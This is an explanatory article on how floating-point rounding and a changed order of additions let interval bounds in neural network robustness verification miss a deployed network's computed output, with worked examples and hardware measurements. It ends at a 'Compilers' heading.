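# Why interval arithmetic bounds can miss the floating-point output of a neural network layer when the order of additions changes

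## What does an interval bound promise, and how does a computer add numbers?

A mathematically correct bound on a neural network's output can still fail to contain the value a computer produces. A sum has one exact value, but a computer rounds after every addition, so its result can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers.

The difference matters in neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of networks, usually robustness. An image classifier may label a picture correctly and then change its answer after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A proof of robustness rules this out for every alteration up to a given size, while testing checks only a sample and can miss one that changes the answer. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten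 eight that a small network still classifies as an eight after an attack program with 200 search steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then finds an alteration within the same size limit that the network classifies as a two.

Many robustness proofs rest on intervals: a lower and an upper bound for each number that the network computes.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is a whole number, called the significand, multiplied by two raised to an exponent. Each format fixes how many binary digits, p, the significand may have. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy format in which p is 3, so no significand exceeds 7. Between 4 and 8, this format contains every whole number. Between 8 and 16, odd numbers need a fourth binary digit, so the format contains only 8, 10, 12 and 14. The gap between neighbours doubles at every power of two.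 Real formats behave the same way, with more digits and a limited range of exponents.

The exact sum of two floating-point numbers often falls into one of these gaps. The IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985, requires a processor to return the exact result, rounded once (Higham, 2020, *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic*). The default is rounding to nearest, which picks the closest floating-point number and, in a tie, the one with the even significand. Directed rounding always goes the same way, either down (towards minus infinity) or up (towards plus infinity). In the toy format, the exact sum of 8 and 1 lies halfway between 8, whose significand is 4, and 10, whose significand is 5. Rounding to nearest therefore gives 8, as does rounding down, while rounding up gives 10.

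Two constants summarise a format. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one operation rounded to nearest, and it equals 2^-p. If fl(a + b) stands for the computed sum, then

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with δ somewhere between −u and u,

as long as the result does not overflow, that is, exceed the largest number in the format. With directed rounding the error can reach 2u.

The other constant is ω (omega), which equals 1/u. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines it as the smallest positive floating-point number whose next larger neighbour is ω + 2. The sum ω + 1 lies exactly halfway between these two numbers, so rounding to nearest gives the one with the even significand, which is ω. In the toy format, ω is 8.

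| Format | Digits p | Unit roundoff u | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 (half precision) | 11 | 2^-11, about 0.0005 | 2^11 = 2,048 |
| float32 (single precision) | 24 | 2^-24, about 0.00000006 | 2^24 = 16,777,216 |
| float64 (double precision) | 53 | 2^-53, about 10^-16 | 2^53, about 9 × 10^15 |

Higham notes that the standard defines float16 only for storage, though people widely compute with it. Neural network training has also popularized bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of exponents but has only 8 significant bits and an ω of 256.

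### Absorption and cancellation

In float32, 16,777,216 + 1 = 16,777,216. This is absorption, the loss of a small number when a processor adds it to a much larger one. A program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 a million times, one at a time, still gets 16,777,216. Boldo and colleagues mention a less artificial example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The true sum grows without limit, but if a program adds the terms in order, its total eventually stops changing.

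Cancellation is the subtraction of nearly equal numbers, which leaves earlier rounding errors large relative to the result. In (ω + 3) − ω, the exact sum ω + 3 is halfway between ω + 2 and ω + 4, and the tie rounds to ω + 4. Subtracting ω then gives 4 instead of 3. The subtraction adds no error because, by a 1974 theorem of Sterbenz, the difference of two floating-point numbers within a factor of two of each other is always exact. The error of 1 comes from the addition. In float32 it is about one part in 17 million of the intermediate total, but a third of the correct answer.

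Together, these two effects make the result of a sum depend on how its terms are grouped. Let a = −ω, b = ω and c = 1. Then (a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1. But b + c rounds to ω because the 1 is absorbed, so a + (b + c) = −ω + ω = 0. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. It is still commutative, because a + b and b + a have the same exact sum and so round to the same number. The result also depends on the number format. Szász and colleagues point out that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64.

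### A neuron as a sum

A neural network mostly computes sums. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get the dot product of inputs and weights, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function, very often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs. The whole layer computes ReLU(Wz + b), where W is the matrix of weights, z is the vector of inputs and b is the vector of biases. Murray (2026) observes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that ReLU adds no rounding of its own, because its result is either its input or zero. All the rounding in such a layer therefore happens in the multiplications and additions.

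The formula doesn't specify the order of the additions. A processor's basic addition takes two numbers, but a neuron with three inputs has four to add, namely the three products r, s and t and the bias b. The processor can add them from left to right, ((r + s) + t) + b, or in pairs, (r + s) + (t + b). Each choice is an evaluation order, which can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers at the leaves and one addition, followed by one rounding, wherever two branches meet. Four numbers allow 15 different trees, even if swapping the two sides of an addition doesn't count as a change. Ten numbers allow 34,459,425, and a neuron in an ordinary network may add hundreds. In exact arithmetic, every tree gives the same total. On a real machine, the software library and the hardware determine which tree is used, largely for speed.

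### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number by a pair of bounds and calculates with the pairs. A ReLU network needs only three rules, where "down" and "up" stand for the two directed roundings:

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [down(a + c), up(b + d)].
- Multiplication by a constant w: [down(wa), up(wb)] if w is positive or zero, and [down(wb), up(wa)] if w is negative, since a negative factor swaps the ends.
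- ReLU: [a, b] becomes [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

Outward rounding means rounding the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up after each operation. It can make the interval wider than necessary, but it never excludes a value that belongs inside.

Interval arithmetic therefore guarantees the inclusion property, which means that if every input lies in its interval, the exact real value of the whole expression lies in the final interval. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies between a + c and b + d, and outward rounding can only widen this range. The same reasoning applies to the other two rules, so the property holds through a calculation of any length. Rump (2012), in *Interval Arithmetic over Finitely Many Endpoints*, proves it for intervals whose endpoints come from a finite set, such as the floating-point numbers.

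If each number in ω + 1 − ω starts as an interval of zero width, working from left to right gives [ω, ω + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. Computing (ω − ω) + 1 instead gives [1, 1], which also contains the exact answer but has zero width. So interval addition is not associative either, as Rump points out, and the width of a bound can depend on the tree. The inclusion property guarantees that the interval from any of these trees contains the exact value, but not that it contains the result a machine computes along a different tree.

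Interval arithmetic does not track where a quantity came from, a well-known weakness unrelated to rounding. If x lies in [0, 1], the rules give [−1, 1] for x − x, although the answer is always 0. Boldo and colleagues call this the dependency problem and note that in the worst case it produces an interval from minus infinity to infinity, which is correct but useless.

### From intervals to a verdict

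Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules to a network layer by layer, starting from an interval for each input and computing an interval for every neuron. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.25. If each input can vary by up to 0.25 in either direction, x₁ lies in [0.25, 0.75] and x₂ in [0, 0.5]. The first neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and the second computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

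For the first neuron, 2x₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and −x₂ in [−0.5, 0]. Their sum lies in [0, 1.5], and adding the bias gives [1, 2.5]. ReLU leaves this unchanged because the whole interval is positive. For the second neuron, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.25, 0.75], which ReLU trims to [0, 0.75]. Every number in this example has a short binary form, so outward rounding doesn't change the bounds.

Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation using the midpoint and half-width of each interval. They pass the midpoints through the layer as ordinary inputs, and the half-widths through it with each weight replaced by its absolute value and the biases left out. For the first neuron the midpoint is 1.75 and the half-width is 0.75, which again gives [1, 2.5]. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer, so bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

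Suppose the two neurons are the network's final scores for two classes, and the first class is the right one. The margin, which is the first score minus the second, is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and at most 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. Since the whole interval [0.25, 2.5] is positive, the first class scores higher for every permitted input, and the program may report robustness as proved.

A program that draws such conclusions is called a verifier. It tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. If the bias had been 0.5 instead of 1, the interval for the margin would have been [−0.25, 2], which includes negative values, and IBP could have concluded nothing. The true margin in that case never falls below 0.5, so the network would be robust, but the verifier would have to answer "unknown" because the intervals for the two neurons ignore that both depend on the same x₁ and x₂. Verifiers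 that can fail in this way are incomplete. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define a complete verifier as one that either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Complete verifiers usually need much more computing time. IBP bounds are often loose for networks that were not trained with them in mind. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep their own IBP bounds tight, which cut the verified error rate on the MNIST set of handwritten digits from 19.32% to 8.05%, with changes to each pixel of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

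A false proof is far worse than an answer of "unknown", so Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, requires the result of any bounding rule to contain f(x) for every x in the input interval, where f is the function that the rule approximates. A verifier is sound if every property that it reports as proved is true. This definition doesn't specify whether the property must be true of the network in real arithmetic or of the network as it runs in floating point. Jia and Rinard write that verifiers typically reason about a network in real arithmetic, while the verifier and the network both run in floating point. Rounding can therefore cause problems in both the verifier's own calculation and the network's, and Murray distinguishes between the two. Outward rounding deals with rounding in the verifier's calculation.

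Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs are true of the real-valued network, which is the mathematical function without any rounding. It is practically sound if its proofs are true of every output that the deployed network can produce. The deployed network is the program as it runs, with a particular number format, hardware, library and evaluation order.

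## How can a correctly computed interval miss the computed sum?

Suppose a computer stores numbers with only three significant decimal digits. Between 100 and 1000 it can store every whole number, but from 1000 on it can store only 1000, 1010, 1020 and so on. A neuron on this computer adds four inputs, each with weight 1, and has no bias. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [4, 5], x₃ lies in [2, 3], and x₄ is always 1000.

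A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets [8, 10] for x₁ + x₂ and [10, 13] after adding x₃. Adding 1000 gives [1010, 1013], which rounds outward to [1010, 1020]. Every step is correct. The exact sum lies between 1010 and 1013 for all permitted inputs, so the final interval contains it, as the inclusion property guarantees.

Suppose the deployed network starts with 1000. After adding x₁, the exact total is at most 1005. Rounding to nearest gives 1000, even at 1005, because a tie between 1000 and 1010 goes to 1000, whose significand, 100, is even. The next two additions also give 1000 for the same reason. Together the three small inputs are large enough to raise the total to 1010, but absorption removes them one at a time. The network therefore outputs 1000 for every input in the box, and 1000 is outside [1010, 1020].

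If the verifier had also started with 1000, it would have computed [1000, 1010], then [1000, 1020] and finally [1000, 1030], which contains both the exact sum and the computed one. The interval [1010, 1020], however, lets the verifier prove that the output always exceeds 1005. This bound holds for the real-valued network, but the deployed network violates it on every input.

### Three numbers are enough

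Adding two numbers gives the same result in either order, so a failure needs at least three. Szász and colleagues use the float64 numbers 1, 1 and ω = 2^53 to prove that interval arithmetic is not practically sound. The sum (1 + 1) + ω needs no rounding, since 2 and ω + 2 are both floating-point numbers, so its interval is the single point ω + 2. In the order (ω + 1) + 1, absorption removes each 1 in turn and the computer returns ω, which is outside that interval.

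Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, sets out the interval and the float64 result for each order. The last column of this table adds the result on a machine that always rounds towards plus infinity:

| Order | Interval | Computed, rounding to nearest | Computed, rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + ω | [ω + 2, ω + 2] | ω + 2 | ω + 2 |
| (ω + 1) + 1 | [ω, ω + 4] | ω | ω + 4 |

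Szász and colleagues treat rounding towards plus infinity as a separate case, because a machine that rounds up never loses the 1s but overshoots instead. The exact sum ω + 1 becomes ω + 2, and the next sum, ω + 3, becomes ω + 4, which is again outside [ω + 2, ω + 2]. Rounding down and rounding towards zero both give ω, just as rounding to nearest does. Changing the rounding mode therefore doesn't remove the problem. The proof also extends beyond plain intervals to variants such as zonotope and polyhedral bounds.

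The same miss can occur with numbers much smaller than 2^53, which would be unusually large in a neural network, because only the ratio between the numbers matters. Dividing all three by ω, a power of two, changes their exponents but not their significands. With 1, u and u, one order therefore gives the interval [1 + 2u, 1 + 2u], and the other gives a computed result of 1. In float32 the two differ by about 0.00000012. Such a miss is tiny compared with the total, but cancellation in a later step can make it serious.

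### When the interval does contain the result

In each row of the table, the interval contains both results that a machine computes in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval always contains the computed value if the interval calculation follows the same tree as the execution.

The proof is by induction, from the leaves of the tree to its root. At a leaf, the machine multiplies an input x by a weight w and rounds. If x lies in [a, b] and w is positive, the exact product lies between wa and wb, so the rounded product lies between down(wa) and up(wb). If w is negative, the two ends swap. A bias is a constant, so its interval is a single point.

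Now take any addition in the tree. Suppose that the computed values of its two branches, p and q, lie in their intervals [a, b] and [c, d]. Then p + q lies between a + c and b + d in exact arithmetic. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so fl(p + q) lies between fl(a + c) and fl(b + d). Rounding down never gives more than another rounding of the same number, and rounding up never gives less. Therefore

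down(a + c) ≤ fl(a + c) ≤ fl(p + q) ≤ fl(b + d) ≤ up(b + d).

The two outermost terms are the ends of the interval that the verifier computes for this addition. If the claim holds for both branches, it also holds for their sum, so repeating this step finitely many times proves it for the root. ReLU preserves the order of numbers and adds no rounding, so the same argument extends to a layer and then to a whole network.

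The inequality also shows that an interval can contain the computed value without outward rounding. A verifier could round both ends the same way as the execution and get a tighter interval. For (ω + 1) + 1, this would be [ω, ω], which contains the computed value but not the exact one, ω + 2. Outward rounding is needed to contain the exact value because, as *Interval Semantics for Standard Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2008) points out, rounding to nearest can go in either direction. With outward rounding and a matching tree, one interval contains both values. In a single-precision example from *Interval Slopes as Numerical Abstract Domain for Floating-Point Variables* (2010), the interval contains both the exact sum, 11101, and the computed sum, which is 11100 because of absorption.

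The proof relies on four assumptions about the execution, and each can fail in practice.

For the computed sum to miss the interval, the execution must add two numbers at a time and round after each addition. Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, writes that most software works this way on hardware that has circuits only for adding two numbers. If the hardware instead adds several numbers at once, finding their exact sum and rounding only at the end, the result stays inside the interval whatever summation tree the verifier uses. The exact sum lies inside every outward-rounded interval, and the ends of the interval are floating-point numbers, so a single rounding cannot carry the sum past them and a miss needs at least two.

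Mikaitis proves that rounding to nearest, towards zero, up and down is monotone, meaning that if x is at most y, then fl(x) is at most fl(y). For rounding to nearest, if x and y lie between neighbouring floating-point numbers a and b, with a below b, the order could reverse only if x rounded to b and y to a. This can't happen when x is below y, because y is closer to b than x is. Mikaitis extends the property by induction to sums of any length in any fixed order, although the matrix units of some graphics processors violate it.

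The verifier must not use a finer number format than the execution. For 16,777,216 + 1, a float64 verifier gets an interval that contains only 16,777,217, while a float32 network computes 16,777,216, even though a sum of two numbers has only one tree. A coarser format is safe for the verifier because its float32 bounds are also float64 numbers, so rounding to float64 cannot carry a value past them. Finding out which format the execution uses can be difficult. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (Revol and Théveny, 2013) describes how a C compiler may keep the intermediate totals of a float32 sum in 64-bit or 80-bit registers, or may stay in float32 so that the processor can do two additions at once.

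*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order of additions as a list of pairs. Each pair gives the positions of two numbers, which the machine replaces with their rounded sum, and the next pair refers to the shortened list. Four numbers allow 18 such lists but only 15 trees, because the two inner additions in (r + s) + (t + b) can happen in either sequence without changing the result. The verifier needs the right tree for every neuron. Many networks come in exchange formats such as ONNX, which describe the layers and their weights but, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), do not contain enough implementation details to support verification at this level.

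### The tighter interval is the one that fails

Szász and colleagues also give a sum in which absorption destroys the entire answer. Its 514 terms are 512 ones, ω and −ω, so the exact sum is 512.

If a verifier adds the ones first, it gets exactly 512. The next total, ω + 512, is also a floating-point number, and subtracting ω leaves 512 again. No step needs rounding, so the interval is [512, 512].

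If the interval sum starts with ω, its lower end stays at ω because rounding down removes every 1. Its upper end rises by 2 each time, since ω + 1 rounds up to ω + 2 and ω + 3 rounds up to ω + 4. After 512 additions the interval is [ω, ω + 1024], and subtracting ω gives [0, 1024]. A deployed network that adds in this order and rounds to nearest stays at ω through all 512 additions, then subtracts ω and returns 0. That result is inside [0, 1024] but far outside [512, 512].

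Both intervals contain the exact value, but [512, 512], which would usually be considered the better one because it has zero width, misses the computed result. All 514 terms are fixed numbers, so the interval widens only when one of the verifier's own additions is inexact and the bounds are rounded outward. Adding the ones first involves no inexact additions, so the interval doesn't account for rounding errors that arise in another order. Starting with ω makes all 512 additions of a 1 inexact, and each of them widens the interval by 2.

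The interval's width therefore measures the rounding in the verifier's own order of additions. A more accurate order improves the verifier's bound on the exact value but can make the bound less likely to contain the result of a less accurate execution. The width alone isn't enough to tell whether the interval misses that result, though. Rump gives the example of summing 1, 3u and −3u, where one order yields the interval [1, 1] and another yields [1 − u, 1 + 2u]. With rounding to nearest, both orders return 1, so even the narrow interval contains both results.

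A verifier could also compute the sum in two orders and keep only the overlap of the two intervals. For the exact value this is valid, because a number that lies in both intervals also lies in their overlap. Revol and Théveny work through an example in float64 with the three intervals [−2^-53, 2^-52], [−1, 2^-52] and [1, 2]. Adding the first two intervals first gives

[−2^-52, 2 + 2^-51],

while adding the last two first gives

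[−2^-53, 2 + 2^-50].

The first result's lower bound is too low, and the second's upper bound is too high. Their overlap, [−2^-53, 2 + 2^-51], is exactly the range of the true sum. Revol and Théveny add that intersecting the results rarely works this well, and that usually no order gives tighter results than the others.

The overlap of the intervals for two orders can miss a computed value. The proof by induction guarantees only that the result of an execution lies in the interval for its own tree. In the example of 514 terms, the overlap of [512, 512] and [0, 1024] is [512, 512], which excludes the computed 0 that [0, 1024] contains. In the example by Revol and Théveny, every result computed with rounding to nearest lies in the overlap. But a machine that rounds down can return −2^-52 in the first order, and one that rounds up can return 2 + 2^-50 in the second, and both values are outside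 the overlap. To cover both orders, a verifier would have to keep the smallest interval that contains both intervals, rather than their overlap.

Intersection is still a natural part of verification. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a verifier that first bounds a neuron with interval arithmetic, then uses linear programming, a slower method, if tighter bounds could help. It keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far, which in exact arithmetic can only improve the result.

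An interval can even miss the exact value if the method for computing it assumes a particular order of additions. Revol and Théveny discuss an algorithm by Rump that multiplies matrices of intervals using three ordinary matrix products instead of four. To bound the rounding error in a product AB, it computes a second product from the absolute values of the entries and multiplies the result by a small factor. The theorem behind this bound requires both products to add their terms in the same order. Revol and Théveny knew of no matrix library that guaranteed this. They suggest either a larger error bound that holds for every order or a program that computes the two products together.

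### Sorting does not find the extremes

Adding 1, 1 and ω gives ω + 2 in increasing order and ω in decreasing order. This might suggest that every other order gives a result between these two, so that computing the sum in both orders is enough to bound it. It might also suggest that increasing order always gives the largest result when all the numbers are positive.

Szász and colleagues refute this with the numbers ω, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, where the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers around ω is 2. In increasing order, the three small numbers add up to 3.75, and ω + 3.75 rounds to ω + 4. In decreasing order, ω + 1.25 rounds to ω + 2, because 1.25 is more than half of the gap. Adding the next 1.25 gives ω + 3.25, which rounds to ω + 4, and adding the last one gives ω + 5.25, which rounds to ω + 6. Decreasing order produces the larger result because rounding turns each addition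 of 1.25 into an increase of 2.

The interval for increasing order, [ω + 2, ω + 4], contains the exact sum, ω + 3.75, but not the computed sum, ω + 6. So an interval of nonzero width can also miss the computed sum, and with rounding to nearest, the computed sum can lie above the interval as well as below it.

Sometimes the computed sum can fall outside the range between the results of the two sorted orders. Take ω and six ones. Increasing order gives ω + 6 and decreasing order gives ω. But suppose the machine first adds the ones in two groups of three. Adding the first group to ω gives ω + 3, a tie that rounds to ω + 4. Adding the second gives ω + 7, a tie that rounds to ω + 8. In the sum of 514 terms, the same grouping splits the 512 ones into 170 groups of three with two left over. Each group raises the total by 4, and the last two ones, added as a pair, raise it by 2. After subtracting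 ω, the machine returns 682, although the exact answer is 512.

The number of trees grows so quickly that trying all of them is impractical for an ordinary neuron. *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors* addresses the related problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error. This problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

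### What a miss does to later layers

A wrong interval for one neuron can change how a verifier treats the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron adds the 514 terms and then a bias of −100. The exact total is 412, and a verifier that adds the ones first gets [412, 412]. A deployed network that starts with ω gets 0 − 100 = −100, which ReLU turns into 0.

The interval for the ReLU's input is entirely positive, so the verifier concludes that the ReLU never changes its input. Tjeng and colleagues call such a ReLU stably active, and their verifier replaces it with the identity function. Szász and colleagues also discuss this replacement. It saves a lot of computation, because a complete verifier otherwise has to check two cases for each ReLU, one in which it passes its input on and one in which it outputs zero. In this example, the ReLU in the deployed network outputs zero, and the verifier never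 checks that case.

Suppose the neuron's output is the score for the correct class, and the other class has a constant score of 200. The verifier computes a margin of 412 − 200 = 212 and reports that it has proved robustness. The deployed network computes scores of 0 and 200 and predicts the wrong class.

Replacing the ReLU with the identity is a separate error from the false bound, and correcting the bound alone would not undo it. If a later step in the verification used the neuron's computed total of −100, the identity would pass −100 to the next layer, while the deployed ReLU passes 0. For a neuron in the next layer that subtracts its input from 50, the verifier would get 150 instead of 50.

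Some tools go further and rebuild the network before they verify it. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, remove ReLUs that their initial bounds show to be always active or always inactive. In their worked example, four of five ReLUs are stable in this sense. One always outputs zero and disappears. The other three act as the identity, so their inputs can go directly into the formula for the output:

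y₁ = x₈ − x₉ + x₁₀ + x₁₁ − x₁₂ becomes y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − x₁₂.

To keep the usual layered structure, the method then merges the always-active neurons into a smaller set. In the experiments, the reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLUs than the originals, and 95 times fewer in the best case.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the reduced network gives the same output as the original for every input in the region. Their proof substitutes equal expressions, which is valid in real arithmetic. In floating point, the reduced network has different weights, because the method multiplies weight matrices together, and it performs different additions. A verifier working on the reduced network therefore cannot follow the deployed network's evaluation order, even if given that order, because the reduced network no longer contains many of the original additions. If one of the initial bounds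 is false for the deployed network, the reduction may also remove a ReLU that does change its input.

Even without such simplifications, the error carries over to later layers. The proof by induction requires the computed values of both branches to lie in their intervals. Once a neuron's computed value falls outside its interval, this condition fails for every later calculation that uses the neuron, and matching the evaluation order from then on does not restore the guarantee. Tjeng and colleagues note that loose bounds on one unit lead to looser bounds in later layers, which gives verifiers a reason to tighten early bounds as much as they can. But Rump proves that narrowing the inputs of an interval operation never widens its result, so an interval that is too narrow in one layer cannot widen the intervals in the next.

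A miss does not always lead to a false proof. In the example with three-digit arithmetic, the claim that the neuron's output exceeds 500 still holds for the deployed network, which computes 1000. The next layer may also give the neuron a weight of zero, or its intervals may be loose enough for other reasons to contain the computed values. But a large weight can magnify the error. If the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 50, the verifier's lower bound is 50,500 and the deployed network computes 50,000, so the gap grows from 10 to 500.

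## Why does the order of additions change between machines and runs?

Because libraries and hardware choose the order of additions, Szász and colleagues describe a deployment environment by its number format, its rounding mode and the set of all trees that can occur in it. If the set contains several trees, the same input can produce different outputs, and a practically sound proof must cover all of them.

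*CertiSum* (2026), a paper on reproducible training, distinguishes three kinds of agreement: between repeated runs on one machine, between different ways of dividing the work among processors, and between different types of hardware. Repeating the same order of additions is enough to make repeated runs agree, but two machines that each repeat their own order can still produce different results.

### Vector registers and cores

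An ordinary processor (CPU) can add several pairs of numbers with one instruction, a technique called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). A 256-bit register holds eight float32 numbers, so a program can keep eight running totals at once. The first, ninth and seventeenth numbers go into the first total; the second, tenth and eighteenth go into the second; and so on. At the end, the program adds the eight totals in pairs.

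The earlier float32 sum has 514 terms, in the order ω, 512 ones, −ω. A single running total gives 0. With eight totals, only the 64 ones added to the same total as ω are lost to rounding. The second total reaches 64 before −ω is added, and that addition is exact because 64 − ω is a float32 number. The other six totals are 64 each, so all eight add up to 448. Four totals, which fit a 128-bit register, give 384, and sixteen, which fit a 512-bit register, give 480.

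*Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that infers the summation tree from the results of such sums. FPRev fills an array with ones and replaces two of them with M and −M, where M is so large (2^127 in float32) that adding the ones to it does not change it. Ones added to M or −M before the two cancel are therefore lost, and the output equals the number of ones outside the smallest subtree that contains both M and −M.

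FPRev finds the order of additions, represented as a tree, by testing a program on chosen inputs. Suppose a loop adds eight numbers two at a time and adds each pair's sum to a running total. The third number is M, the fifth is −M, and the rest are 1s, with M so large that rounding discards any 1s added to M or −M. Only the last two 1s are added after M and −M cancel, so the output is 2. The other six numbers therefore make up the smallest subtree containing both M and −M. Repeating the test with M and −M in other positions reveals the whole tree. For 16 numbers, trying every possible tree can take more than 24 hours, while FPRev takes less than 0.01 seconds.

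Xie and colleagues found that NumPy, a widely used Python library, adds up an array in the same order on three Intel and AMD processors. For 8 to 128 numbers, it keeps eight running totals. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) also reports eight totals within blocks of 128 numbers on an Apple M3 Max. But when NumPy multiplied an 8 × 8 matrix by a vector, two of the three processors kept two running totals for each output and the third kept one. Matrix products matter more than array sums for neural networks, because a layer is a matrix product. Libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit the processor's fast memory, and the block size determines where one partial sum ends and the next begins.

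Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how such differences affect complete image classifiers. They ran fixed, trained networks on fixed inputs on 75 platforms and found up to 26 different output vectors for a single input. On the 64 platforms without a graphics processor, the number ranged from 3 to 16, depending on the network, and repeated runs on the same platform always gave the same output.

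To find the cause, Schlögl and colleagues compared nine processor generations with two cores each. The outputs fell into five groups, which matched the SIMD instructions that each generation supports. With four cores, the output of Intel's Ice Lake no longer differed from that of its predecessors Skylake and Cascade Lake. With 16 cores, all the Intel generations except the two oldest gave the same output. The researchers explain that each core's share of the work had become too small to fill the wide registers. A customer who rents a larger machine from a cloud provider may therefore change the order of additions without changing the program.

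The differences were usually tiny. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors produced a confidence of 0.98742348 for a picture of a shirt, and an AMD processor produced 0.98742346. The label rarely changed for natural images, but researchers at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, have constructed images whose label depends on which mathematics library is used.

### Trees and races on graphics processors

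A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, so a single running total would leave most of it idle. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alternative. A block of threads adds the first half of its n numbers to the second half, pair by pair, which leaves n/2 numbers. It repeats this until one number is left, after log₂ n rounds. Programmers tune the number of blocks to the GPU. In the fastest sums that Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed, the number was 128 on an Nvidia V100 and 512 on the newer GH200, so the two GPUs added the numbers in different orders.

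The program must then combine the partial sums from all the blocks. It can wait for the last block and add them in a fixed order, or each block can add its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The second method uses atomic addition, an instruction that ensures no contribution is lost when several threads update the same number, but doesn't fix the order of the additions. With the earlier numbers 1, 1 and ω in three blocks, the total is ω + 2 if ω arrives last and ω otherwise. The same program on the same machine can therefore return different results between runs.

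CPUs can show the same effect. OpenMP, a standard for parallel programs, does not specify the order in which threads combine their results. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one sum ten times on a CPU and got five different float64 results, which agreed to 15 significant digits.

For plain sums, there is little reason to accept an order that changes between runs. Atomic addition of the partial sums was only 0.2% faster than a fixed tree on the V100 and 7.8% faster on the GH200, and a fixed order was the fastest method on an AMD MI250X. Atomic addition can save much more time in operations such as index_add in PyTorch, a popular neural network library. This operation adds the rows of one array to rows of another at listed positions, and many rows may have the same target. On an Nvidia H100, the atomic version took 13 microseconds and the fixed-order version took 161.

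Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the PyTorch operations that the documentation lists as non-deterministic. In 10,000 runs on the H100, nine of these operations gave varying results. They then trained a small network on a graph of 2,708 scientific papers and their citations, with index_add as the only source of variation. Each of 1,000 training runs produced a different set of weights. Another of their tests is more relevant to verification, which starts from finished weights. They trained with a fixed order of additions, so that the weights were always the same, and used atomic addition only when running the trained network. On average, 12% of the output values still differed from the fixed-order result.

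Such races are less common in other networks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a language model usually needs no atomic additions to produce text. In a GPU test, multiplying the same two 2048 × 2048 matrices 1,000 times gave identical results every time. Schlögl and colleagues also ruled out races as a cause of the variation in their image classifiers. Yao, Su and colleagues, however, write in *TAO* (2026) that parallel execution reorders operations even with the software's determinism settings on. The measurements support this for particular operations, but not for ordinary matrix products on one GPU with the same shapes and software.

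### Batch size and shape

A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch. In exact arithmetic, the batch size does not affect any single answer. On a GPU, however, it can change which program, called a kernel, carries out an operation.

For a large matrix product, a library cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one GPU core, which computes every dot product in the tile in full. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 1024 × 1024 output cut into 128 × 128 tiles makes 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The library may then divide each dot product among several cores and add the partial sums afterwards, a method called split-K. A small batch makes a small output, so the order of additions for one user's request can depend on how many other people are using the server.

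Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of a batch of 2,048. The two results for the row differed by up to 1,669.25. The gap is this large because of cancellation. The matrix entries range from −1000 to 1000, and the exact answers are at most about 1.7 million. But a running total from left to right passes a billion on the way, and neighbouring float32 numbers of that size are 64 apart.

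The same problem arises in attention, which a language model uses to combine information from earlier parts of a text. Some software adds up the stored results for old text separately from the results for new text. With blocks of 32 positions, 80 old positions need three blocks and 48 new positions need two. If all 128 positions are new, they need only four blocks, so the additions are grouped differently. The result for a word can therefore depend on how the server divided the text.

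### Compilers

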